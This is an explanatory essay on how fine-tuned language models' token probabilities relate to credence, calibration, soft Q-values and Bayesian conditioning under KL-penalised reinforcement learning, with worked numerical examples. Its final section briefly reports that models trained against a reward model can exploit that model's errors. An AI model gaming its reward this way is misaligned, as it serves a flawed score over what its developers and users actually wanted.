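# Reading fine-tuned language model log-probabilities as soft Q-values and implicit rewards

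## Language model probabilities before and after reinforcement learning

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Developers first train the network on a very large body of writing, which is called pretraining. After pretraining, the probabilities are estimates of how the text will continue. Most models then go through further training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's answers and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The tuned network still computes probabilities in the same format and from the same final layer, but they now give the probability of each action the trained system could take.

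Researchers often read these probabilities as confidence. If a chatbot gives probability 0.9 to the word "Yes", they take it to be 90% confident that the answer is yes. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe this practice as common and doubt that it has a firm basis. The mathematics of reinforcement learning suggests a different reading, in which a tuned model's probabilities encode how much reward each continuation would earn.

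### From scores to probabilities

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token the network's last layer computes a logit, an unnormalised score that can be any real number. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Token k, with logit x_k, receives

p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. The exponential makes every score positive and keeps the scores in order, and the division makes the results sum to 1. Only differences between logits matter. Add 5 to all of them and no probability moves.

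At temperature T = 1, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The leading token's probability rises to 0.87 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at T = 2. The user picks the temperature, so the user can make the output look more or less confident without changing the network. Keeling and Street give this as a reason to be cautious about inferring confidence from the output. The natural fix, which they also suggest, is to use the temperature used in training, typically 1.

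To generate text, a program samples one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. The probability of a whole response is therefore the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If "David" has probability 0.9 as the first word of an answer and "Fincher" has probability 0.98 after "David", the answer "David Fincher" has probability 0.88. A long answer can have a tiny probability even when every token in it was likely. For example, fifty tokens at 0.8 each give about 0.000014. To avoid handling such small numbers, programs work with log-probabilities, which are added instead of multiplied (here the sum is about −11.2).

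### What pretraining rewards

During pretraining, the network receives a real text up to some point and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The log loss is the negative of this score.

Suppose that after a certain kind of passage the corpus continues with "yes" 70% of the time and with "no" 30% of the time, and that the model gives "yes" probability q. Its average score is

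0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q).

The slope of this expression is 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7, where the average score is −0.61. The average falls to −0.76 at q = 0.9 and to −1.39 at q = 0.99, because the score for a "no" becomes so low. A scoring rule is strictly proper if its average is highest only when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) applies this definition to text, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the proof for the yes-or-no case.

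The result also holds for whole texts. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, show that maximising the average log-probability of the corpus is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the corpus distribution to the model. The KL divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q measures how much they differ by averaging log(P/Q) over draws from P. It is zero only when P and Q are the same.

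No real network reaches that minimum, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect decent probabilities well short of it. One crude way to adjust a model is to multiply the probability of every text above some threshold probability by the same factor, then renormalise. If the model gave those texts too much or too little total probability, some factor other than 1 would lower the loss. So a network flexible enough to make this correction, and trained until small changes no longer help, should have that total about right.

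Log loss trains a model to match frequencies in text, and people don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, cite the finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. They also point out that if 10% of people say that the Earth is flat, a good model of what people say should give that statement a probability of 10%, which would be wrong for a model of the Earth. Even before reinforcement learning, then, a pretrained model's probability is a fair estimate about the world only where the corpus describes the world accurately.

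### The stages after pretraining

Open training recipes usually start with supervised fine-tuning, followed by direct preference optimisation and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting what text a model saw in training, follows one such recipe, Tülu 3. Wang and colleagues write all of these stages in a common form, in which each training step changes the log-probability of a token and a weight sets the direction and strength of the change. In pretraining, the weight is 1 for every token in the corpus, whatever its quality.

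Supervised fine-tuning keeps the weight at 1 but changes the training texts to prompts paired with good responses. This raises the probability of similar responses and, since probabilities sum to 1, lowers the probability of other continuations a web page might have contained. Matching the frequencies in the training data still minimizes the log loss, but that data is now a curated set of helpful answers.

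Preference training starts from comparisons, in which a human or an AI rater marks one of two responses as better. In the version known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In this setting the language model is a policy, written π: a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, the actions here being tokens or whole responses. The training maximises

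average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The reference model π_ref is the model from which this training starts. The second term, the KL penalty, penalizes the policy for moving away from π_ref, and β sets the penalty's strength. One line of work interprets the reference model in this objective as a Bayesian prior. The weight on a response y to a prompt x is r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which is its reward minus a penalty that grows as its probability rises relative to π_ref. A response gains probability when its weight is above the policy's average for that prompt and loses probability when it is below.

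Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the fixed pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning against a reward model remain in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, uses the latter for open-ended questions, so that the reward model scores responses the policy has just generated.

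Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, developers can reward correctness alone, giving 1 if the program accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Training raises the probability of accepted answers and lowers that of the rest. The reward scores each answer separately and doesn't depend on whether the model's probabilities match any target distribution. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) note in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* that such training can leave a policy with most of its probability on one answer even when several are plausible.

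*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared two older families of pretrained models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions that had gone through RLHF. The RLHF versions were worse at predicting every kind of text tested, including chat transcripts. When writing their own text, however, they gave the top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, against well below 0.7 for the pretrained models. On human-written text, their probabilities were, if anything, slightly less concentrated than before RLHF.

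Some of the concentration comes from learning the answer format, not from shifting probability between the possible answers. When a prompt asks for a choice between red and blue, a pretrained model puts some of its probability on other tokens. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) compared pretrained and chat versions of models on prompts like this and found that nearly all the chat versions put more of their probability on the relevant tokens.

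### Credence, preference and calibration

A credence is a degree of belief that a proposition is true. Mentalist philosophers think credences are real psychological states that help cause behaviour, while behaviourists think they are constructs that an observer derives from an agent's choices. Keeling and Street argue that people who attribute credences to language models usually mean this in the mentalist sense.

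A preference ranks outcomes by how desirable they are, unlike a credence, which concerns what is true. Preferences are usually represented numerically by reward, which the RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background* defines as a scalar that indicates how desirable an action or state is. The preferences in "preference training" are the raters', and the term doesn't imply that the trained policy has preferences of its own.

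Keeling and Street show that it is hard to get from the probabilities a language model assigns to tokens to its credence in a proposition. Equating its credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club* with the probability of "Yes" when someone asks leaves out other affirmations, such as "yes", "sure" and "absolutely". We can add those in, then divide by the total for affirmations and denials to correct for the probability that goes to irrelevant tokens like "triangle". But this still leaves out "probably" and "perhaps", which also express attitudes to the proposition, and there is no obvious way to weigh a 12% probability of "probably" against a 70% probability of "Yes". Rewording the question also changes the numbers. These problems don't prove that the model lacks a credence, but they do mean that nobody can determine one just by looking at token probabilities.

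Calibration is a property that we can test without settling any of that. It is agreement between confidence and frequency. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

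ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / L) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

Here B_m is the m-th bin and L is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives five answers, two with confidence 0.9 and three with confidence 0.6.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.20. A low ECE doesn't show that a model can tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. A model that gave all five answers a confidence of 0.6 would have an ECE of 0, because three of the five are correct.

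### The forced yes-or-no case

Suppose now that a model has a credence of 0.7 that the answer to some question is yes. It must output "Yes" or "No", and it receives a reward of 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong. Let p be the probability with which it outputs "Yes". Its expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,

which rises all the way to p = 1. Always answering "Yes" earns 0.70 on average. Answering "Yes" 70% of the time, in line with the credence, earns only 0.58. Wagner and Abend make the same point with a biased coin: someone who wants to predict the toss correctly should call the likelier side every time.

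So the best policy outputs "Yes" with probability 1 while the credence stays at 0.7. Under the log loss, a forecaster with the same credence does best by reporting 0.7. Credences of 0.51 and 0.99 both lead to p = 1, so the output probability shows only whether the credence is above or below 0.5. If we read p as confidence, the model would appear 100% confident on many questions like this one, but only 70% of its answers would be right.

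Changing the scoring rule can change a model's behaviour without changing its beliefs. Kalai and colleagues observe that under plain right-or-wrong marking, "I don't know" never has a higher expected score than a guess. They propose telling the model a threshold t, then giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.5 the deduction is 1 point. Our model gives "Yes" a 0.7 probability of being correct, so its expected score for answering "Yes" is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and it should answer. At t = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points and the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it should always output "I don't know".

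The case is idealised because it assumes that the model starts with a credence and that training reaches the optimum. In practice the KL penalty keeps p below 1, and the size of the gap may still partly reflect the credence.

Tests of real models are consistent with this picture. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training only for correctness leaves models over-confident in wrong answers. But these results could also occur if the models' credences had themselves become worse.

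Smolin and Wilder (2026) report a more relevant experiment in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked each model 16 questions about every case in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of survey experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. From some of a model's answers they inferred a single number per case, a latent degree of belief, and used it to predict the remaining answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time. In weaker models the chance of choosing an action rose only loosely with the inferred belief, while in stronger ones it came closer to a step, with one action below a threshold and the other above it. The forced case predicts a step for a good decision-maker, and near the step a modest difference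 in belief becomes a near-certain difference in action. Because the belief was inferred from behaviour, the result doesn't show where in the network it might be, or whether reinforcement learning produced the step.

A tuned model's probability of "Yes" could be interpreted in four ways. It could still be a credence, perhaps a distorted one, in which case it should track how often yes is true, possibly after a fixed correction. It could be an estimate of desirability, meaning how well "Yes" would score, in which case it should change when the scoring changes and the evidence doesn't. It could be a mixture of the reference model's predictions and an adjustment for reward, which would be difficult to separate. Or it could be neither a credence nor an estimate of desirability, but a by-product of training that shifts with the wording of the question in ways that fit no stable belief or ranking,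 while whatever the model does represent about the answer is elsewhere in the network.

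## Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as inference

In the forced yes-or-no case, the best policy gives one answer a probability of 1, so its output reveals little about how good that answer is. If the training objective also adds a bonus for randomness, the best policy gives every action some probability, and an exact formula relates that probability to the reward the action leads to. Bayes' rule gives the same formula if we treat success as observed and infer which actions came before it.

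### The entropy bonus

Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states and actions. For a language model, the state s is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action a is the next token. Each action earns a reward r(s, a), often zero until the response is complete, and leads to a next state s′. The return is the sum of the rewards up to the end. The ordinary Q-value of an action is the highest average return that any policy can get after taking it:

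Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + average over s′ of max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)

This is the Bellman equation, and one can solve it backwards from the final step. Always picking the action with the highest Q* is optimal, so an agent that knows Q* gains nothing by acting at random.

Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, wanted simulated robots to learn every good way of doing a task, since such a policy is a better starting point for later training. They therefore used an objective that adds an entropy bonus to the reward at each step. The entropy of a policy in a state is

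H(π) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s),

which is 0 when one action has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, log k, when k actions are equally likely. The policy now maximises the average of the summed r + βH, where β sets how much randomness is worth in units of reward.

Consider a single state in which the Q-values are already known. The best policy there maximises

Σ_a π(a|s) [Q(s, a) − β log π(a|s)].

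Moving a little probability from one action to another changes this sum in proportion to the difference between their bracketed terms. At the maximum no such move helps, so the bracket must have the same value for every action. Call that value V(s). Rearranging gives the policy, and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 gives V:

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

V(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a) / β)

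V(s) is also the most that the policy can achieve from s, counting both reward and entropy, so the step before should use it:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + average over s′ of V(s′)

The equations for V and Q are the soft Bellman equations. They differ from the ordinary Bellman equations only in replacing the maximum over actions with a log of summed exponentials, which approaches the maximum as β goes to 0. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), applying them repeatedly from any starting guess converges as fast as applying the ordinary equations. The policy is a softmax with Q/β as the logits, which is why some researchers read a tuned language model's logits as Q-values.

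### Why a soft Q-value is not just a measure of quality

The Q in these equations includes the entropy of everything that comes later. Suppose β = 1 and a response starts with token A or B. Token A has two possible completions, with rewards 1 and 0, and token B has one, with reward 1. The ordinary Q-values are equal because the best completion after either token has reward 1.

With the entropy bonus, Q(A) = ln(e + 1) = 1.31 and Q(B) = ln(e) = 1, so the policy picks A with probability 0.58, even though B leads to a higher average reward. Only 0.73 of Q(A) is average reward, because after A the policy still picks the bad completion 27% of the time. The other 0.58 is the entropy of the choice between the two completions.

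Now replace the bonus with a KL penalty towards a reference model that picks uniformly at each step. The same derivation goes through with log(π/π_ref) in place of log π, and the soft value becomes

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a) / β).

The value after A is now ln((e + 1)/2) = 0.62, against 1 after B, and A's probability falls to 0.41.

| Text | Reward | Probability with entropy bonus | Probability with KL penalty |
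|---|---|---|---|
| A, good completion | 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| A, bad completion | 0 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| B, only completion | 1 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| All texts starting with A | | 0.58 | 0.41 |

For a single choice among k options, the two objectives give the same policy, because entropy and the KL divergence from a uniform distribution differ only by a constant, log k. Over several steps, k varies with the path taken, so the objectives can give different policies. The entropy bonus counts every continuation equally, whereas the KL penalty weights each one by its probability under the reference model. Three completions with zero reward would give A a Q-value of ln 3 = 1.10 under the entropy bonus, which is more than B's guaranteed reward, but a Q-value of 0 under the KL penalty.

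*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that one can give a state any soft value by adding new states after it. So a high soft Q-value may mean that the continuations are good, that there are many of them, or that the reference model already favoured the good ones.

### The optimality variable

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the soft equations without starting from an objective. At each step t he adds a binary variable O_t, which is 1 if the step was "optimal". Including β, its probability is

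P(O_t = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a) / β).

If rewards can be positive this exceeds 1 and isn't a probability. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) calls that harmless for the inference, and Levine notes that one can subtract the highest possible reward first. (In text of varying length, the subtraction should happen once per response, since subtracting at every token would penalise long responses.)

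Next, suppose someone tells us that every step was optimal, and we ask which actions were probably taken. We need a prior p(a|s), the probability of each action before we hear this. Let M(s, a) be the probability that this step and all later ones are optimal, given that the agent is in s and takes a. Let M(s) be the same probability before the agent has chosen. If each action leads to a single known next state, then

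M(s, a) = exp(r(s, a) / β) × M(s′)

M(s) = Σ_a p(a|s) M(s, a).

The calculation starts from M = 1 after the last step and works towards the first, and for this reason the M's are called backward messages. Write Q for β log M(s, a) and V for β log M(s). The first line becomes Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), and the second becomes the soft value with p in the role of π_ref. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of an action, given that everything from here on is optimal:

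π(a|s) = p(a|s) × M(s, a) / M(s)

log π(a|s) = log p(a|s) + (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β

The advantage, Q − V, measures how much the action's value exceeds the soft value of the situation. Conditioning adds the advantage divided by β to the action's log-probability.

In the two-token example, subtracting 1 from each reward gives the three completions probabilities of 1, 0.37 and 1 of being optimal. The chance of an optimal completion is (1 + 0.37)/2 = 0.68 after A and 1 after B. With equal priors, the posterior probability of A is 0.68/1.68 = 0.41, the same as under the KL penalty. Levine assumes a uniform prior and drops it from his equations. Dropping it makes no difference when every state offers the same number of actions, but here it would change the probability of A from 0.41 to 0.58.

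As β shrinks, the bad completion's relative weight goes to zero and the calculation approaches conditioning on a plain success event. A's probability then approaches 1/3, because a uniform reference model produces the good A text half as often as the B text. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) contrasts this kind of conditioning with Levine's exponential weighting.

The recursion is older than Levine's tutorial. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* studied a controller that changes the transition probabilities of a random process, with a KL-divergence penalty on the change. Exponentiating the values made the Bellman equation linear, with the same form as the recursion for M. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) credits Todorov with recognising this as message passing. It adds that the controller's whole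 objective is a single KL divergence, so finding the best control is the same problem as inferring a distribution over trajectories.

In one of their examples, a tower of four blocks is moved, one block at a time, to the opposite side of a ring. They fixed the first and last arrangements and inferred the moves in between. The first block goes left or right with equal probability. Both directions work, so the 50% probability doesn't reflect doubt about which one is correct.

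Other frameworks put the goal elsewhere in the model. Active inference, for instance, writes goals as priors over observations.

### When users and tools respond at random

Appending a token to a text always produces the same longer text, so the policy's choices are the only random part of a response. Conditioning on success can therefore change only those choices, which makes the inference exact for a model writing a single response.

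A conversation or a task with tools is different, because the next state also depends on what a user types or what a program returns. Conditioning on success then changes the probabilities of those replies too. Levine shows that the Q-value becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log(average over s′ of exp(V(s′) / β)),

which gives far too much weight to the best outcomes.

Suppose that β = 1 and an assistant can either answer from memory, for a certain reward of 5, or call a tool that works 10% of the time. Calling the tool earns 10 if it works and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. But the formula gives the call a Q-value of ln(0.1e¹⁰ + 0.9) = 7.70, and with equal priors the assistant calls the tool with probability 0.94. If the assistant called the tool, learning that the task went well raises the probability that the tool worked from 0.1 to more than 0.999. This inference is correct for a past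 success, but planning with it is wishful thinking because the assistant has no influence over whether the tool works. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the same bias in planners that condition on reaching a goal.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, had already avoided the problem. They wanted to predict an agent's actions from examples of its behaviour. An agent doesn't know how the world will respond until after it acts, so they let each action depend only on the states revealed so far and maximised entropy under that restriction. This gives the soft Bellman equation with a plain average over next states. In their setting, the softmax probabilities are an observer's predictions of the agent's actions.

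Levine reaches the same equation by considering only distributions over trajectories that keep the environment's true probabilities, and picking the one closest in KL divergence to the posterior. Under this restriction, the tool's Q-value is 1, and the assistant calls it with probability 0.02. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) uses the same restriction and notes that a common approximation without it biases the inferred dynamics towards high-value states. However, the restriction means that the policy no longer comes from simply conditioning on success, which Levine finds "a bit unsatisfying".

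### The agent's uncertainty about its environment

An agent that is still learning doesn't know the environment's true probabilities, so it can't keep them fixed. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that the framework uses the agent's best estimates of the rewards and ignores how uncertain those estimates are.

A simple example is a one-step task that the agent repeats many times. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives either +2 every time or −2 every time. All the other actions give slightly less than 1. If the agent thinks both possibilities for action 2 are equally likely and has more than six rounds to play, it should try action 2 immediately. At worst, it gets 3 less than action 1 would have given in a single round, and at best it gets 1 more in every round.

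Soft Q-learning, the algorithm based on the soft Bellman equations, uses only action 2's average reward, which is 0. With 100 actions, it picks action 2 with probability of about 0.004 at β = 1 and below one in a million at β = 0.1, even though the agent's credence that action 2 is the best action is 0.5. The policy, which the framework calls a posterior over actions given optimality, can therefore be very far from the probability that an action is optimal.

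An older method, Thompson sampling, matches the two by design. Before each round it draws one possible environment from the agent's beliefs and takes the best action for that environment, so it would first pick action 2 half the time. In large problems, drawing an environment can take too much computation. O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend K-learning, which keeps the softmax and the soft values but adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried and changes β on a fixed schedule. In the notation used here, the bonus is σ²/(2βn), where n counts earlier tries and σ is a constant.

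In the one-step task, K-learning can skip the approximate bonus and score each action by β log(average of exp(reward / β)), averaging over the agent's beliefs. At β = 0.1, action 2 scores 1.93, and the softmax picks it 99% of the time. The same formula overrated the unreliable tool, which stays unreliable however often the agent tries it. The optimism helps here because action 2's reward is unknown but fixed, so the agent learns it from one try.

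With even odds on action 2, the average total shortfall from perfect play is 1.5 for the best possible learner, 2 for Thompson sampling and at most 2.2 for K-learning. For soft Q-learning, it grows in proportion to the number of actions, even with the best choice of β. O'Donoghue and colleagues also ran all three algorithms on a grid where the only positive reward lies at the end of an unbroken run of moves that each carry a small penalty. Only K-learning and Thompson sampling coped with large grids, whether they stored values in tables or in small neural networks.

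They accept that soft methods work very well where exploration isn't the bottleneck, and they leave open whether K-learning's advantage would carry over to large problems. They also allow a weaker reading of the framework, in which its probabilities are "dummy variables" in an optimisation and are not meant to measure how likely an action is to be best.

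## KL-regularised fine-tuning as Bayesian conditioning

If we treat a language model's whole response as one action, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective has a one-line formula in the form of Bayes' rule. The formula conditions on the response counting as good, which is different from the response being true.

### The optimum

Here y is a response and r(y) is its reward, with the prompt left out of the notation. As before, training maximises the average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

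Now define a distribution that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves in a few lines that π* is the best policy. Taking logs gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

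β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero only at π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Since β log Z is the soft value V of the prompt, log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + (r(y) − V)/β, which is the identity from the last section. (DPO solves the same equation for r.)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood that the text is "optimal" in Levine's sense, and π* is the posterior. In their example, r(y) is the log-probability that text y is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r(y)) is that probability, and π* is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

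There may be no setting of the network's weights that produces π* exactly. Training adjusts the weights to make KL(π ‖ π*) as small as possible, which is called variational inference. Other methods can approximate the same posterior. The simplest is to discard unacceptable responses and sample again, which changes what users see but not the network's log-probabilities.

### Collapse without the penalty

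Without the KL term, the objective is the average reward. Moving probability from any text to one with a higher reward raises the average, so the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-reward text. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it, because the collapsed policy is the optimum.

If several texts tie for the highest reward, any distribution over them maximises the objective. Ma and colleagues prove this for RLVR, where even a model that always gives the same accepted answer is optimal. In practice, training can produce such a narrow distribution. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman gave a model a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". Infinitely many sentences qualify and a second mention adds no reward, but the model converged on a narrow range of texts that repeated the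 word as often as possible.

With the KL term, the objective has a single optimum, π*, which multiplies the reference model's probability of every accepted text by the same factor. If one correct proof is twice as likely as another under the reference model, it is also twice as likely under π*. As β shrinks towards 0, π* approaches the reference model conditioned on acceptance, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. At exactly β = 0, the optimum is no longer unique, because every policy that produces only accepted texts is equally good.

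### What the posterior is about

Suppose a reference model gives two contradictory claims, A and B, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The reward for B is 1 higher, and β is 0.5. B's weight is multiplied by exp(1/0.5) = 7.39, so

π*(A) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 7.39) = 0.24.

Claim A was more likely than claim B before fine-tuning and is less likely after it, although no evidence about the world has arrived. Perhaps the raters found B more reassuring. The posterior is the probability of a text given that it counts as good, not the probability that its claim is true.

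The same numbers could describe a justified change in belief. If a fact-checker who is right 88% of the time picks B, that verdict is about 7.3 times as likely if B is true as if A is, so someone who started with a credence of 0.7 in A should now have a credence of 0.24. π* tracks truth in this way only if the reference probabilities were reasonable credences to begin with and r/β equals the log-likelihood of real evidence, up to a constant. The first condition is doubtful because preference training usually starts from a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes each stage's posterior as the next stage's prior, so the "prior" may already contain earlier judgements about what counts as good.

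Even a reward that depends only on truth isn't enough to keep a model calibrated. Suppose a perfect checker gives 1 for the true claim and 0 for the false one, and the model is trained on many questions that it can't tell apart, so it must use the same probabilities for all of them. A is true in 70% of the questions, and the reference model already gives A a probability of 0.7. The average reward is then 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and at β = 0.5 the optimum raises A's probability to 0.84, because training counts the frequency of A a second time. Korbak observes that nothing in the objective explicitly encourages uncertainty estimates that match a model's error rate. He suggests that fixing this may require feedback on a whole distribution of responses rather than on one response at a time.

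### β as the strength of the evidence

Halving β squares the likelihood. At β = 0.5, each reward counts as if two independent judges had given it at β = 1. At β = 0.1, it counts as if ten had, and A's probability in the example falls to about 0.0001. The developer gives the rewards this extra weight by choosing a smaller β, without collecting any more judgements.

For a reward of 0 or 1, the log-odds that a response is accepted rise by exactly 1/β. Dymetman uses this to show that β alone does not determine the acceptance rate. To get 90% of responses accepted, β should be 0.23 if the reference model's acceptance rate is 10%, and 0.45 if it is 50%. He argues that developers would do better to choose the acceptance rate they want and calculate β from it.

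The first RLHF work on language models adjusted β during training. As the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains, the developers chose a target KL divergence, and a controller raised β by up to 2% per update when the policy was too far from the reference model and lowered it when the policy was too close. In Bayesian terms, they decided in advance how far the posterior should be from the prior, then adjusted the strength of the evidence to fit. This is a sensible way to keep training stable, but it makes it hard to treat the tuned probabilities as the result of weighing evidence.

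### Whether training reaches the posterior

The Bayesian conditioning result describes the optimum of KL-regularised fine-tuning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) names a stronger claim, the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, under which RLHF in practice is well modelled as producing a predictive model that implements some conditional of the pretrained distribution. Korbak's thesis distinguishes this hypothesis from the mathematical result, which holds only in the limit. Even if the hypothesis is true, developers may not know which conditional they have, since training for "helpfulness" could condition on something other than what they intended.

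Correctness-only rewards allow a fairly direct test of the conditioning view, because exact conditioning preserves the proportions among accepted answers. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) proposes a suitable measure, the effective number of distinct valid strategies among a model's successes. This is the exponential of the entropy of those strategies, so it equals 2 for two equally common strategies and approaches 1 as one strategy becomes dominant. Moving probability from wrong answers to right ones doesn't count as collapse. If all valid solutions earn the same reward, the effective number should be the same for π* as for the reference model, whatever the value of β.

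Real training often departs from exact conditioning. Dymetman cites several studies in which RLVR improved accuracy on a single attempt but reduced the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct, sometimes below the reference model's. Exact conditioning couldn't cause this drop on the prompts it was applied to, because it raises the chance of an accepted answer on each of them.

One reason is that gradient ascent on the average reward takes a different path from conditioning. In a toy policy with three possible answers, each with its own logit, an average training step changes an answer's logit in proportion to the answer's probability times the gap between its reward and the policy's average reward. If two answers are correct, the logit of the more likely one therefore rises faster. The table compares the two procedures when each reaches 90% accuracy.

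| | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Optimum with KL penalty (β = 0.33) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gradient ascent, no KL penalty | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

At 99% accuracy, conditioning would give the two correct answers probabilities of 0.66 and 0.33, while gradient ascent gives them 0.92 and 0.07. Stopping early keeps the policy closer to the reference model, and Korbak and colleagues have defended it as another way of updating a prior. But in this example the stopped policy isn't π* for any β, because training has changed the ratio between the correct answers.

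A KL penalty doesn't guarantee the right proportions either. Dymetman trained a small model to write three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and accepted the result if the first and last tokens matched. The model generated the third token based only on the second, so it couldn't represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would put about half its probability on the other six accepted sequences. At small β, even a slight gain in acceptance outweighs a large loss of variety, and this model could most easily produce accepted sequences by repeating the same token.

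Dymetman expects large language models to behave similarly, since memorising one good answer is easier than reproducing the right proportions of all the good answers. He presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a proof. Limited capacity doesn't fully explain the collapse. When he let the small model see both earlier tokens, it could represent the filtered model, but gradient ascent still collapsed at small β.

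A larger β can delay collapse, but *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that raising this KL coefficient to 0.04 in mathematical training also substantially lowered accuracy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the average-reward objective, which the KL term counteracts but does not change, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability. Some developers drop the KL penalty. The RLHF Book shows a run on the open model OLMo 2 with β = 0, in which the reward rose over about a million episodes while the divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated. The formula for π* doesn't apply to such runs because it divides by β.

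Korbak and colleagues note that the Bayesian view had yet to explain why the average reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. The formula for π* gives this relation if rewards are normally distributed under the reference model with standard deviation σ. The average reward under π* is then σ²/β higher than under the reference model, and the divergence is σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL). But this compares optima at different values of β, whereas the regularity was observed over the course of training, so it is at best weak support for the conditioning hypothesis.

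### When the reward model is wrong

A reward model's scores can be badly wrong on text very different from the comparisons it was trained on, and Korbak and colleagues note that language models trained against it can exploit the errors. The posterior is then conditioned on a high score from the reward model, when developers wanted to condition it on people judging the text good.

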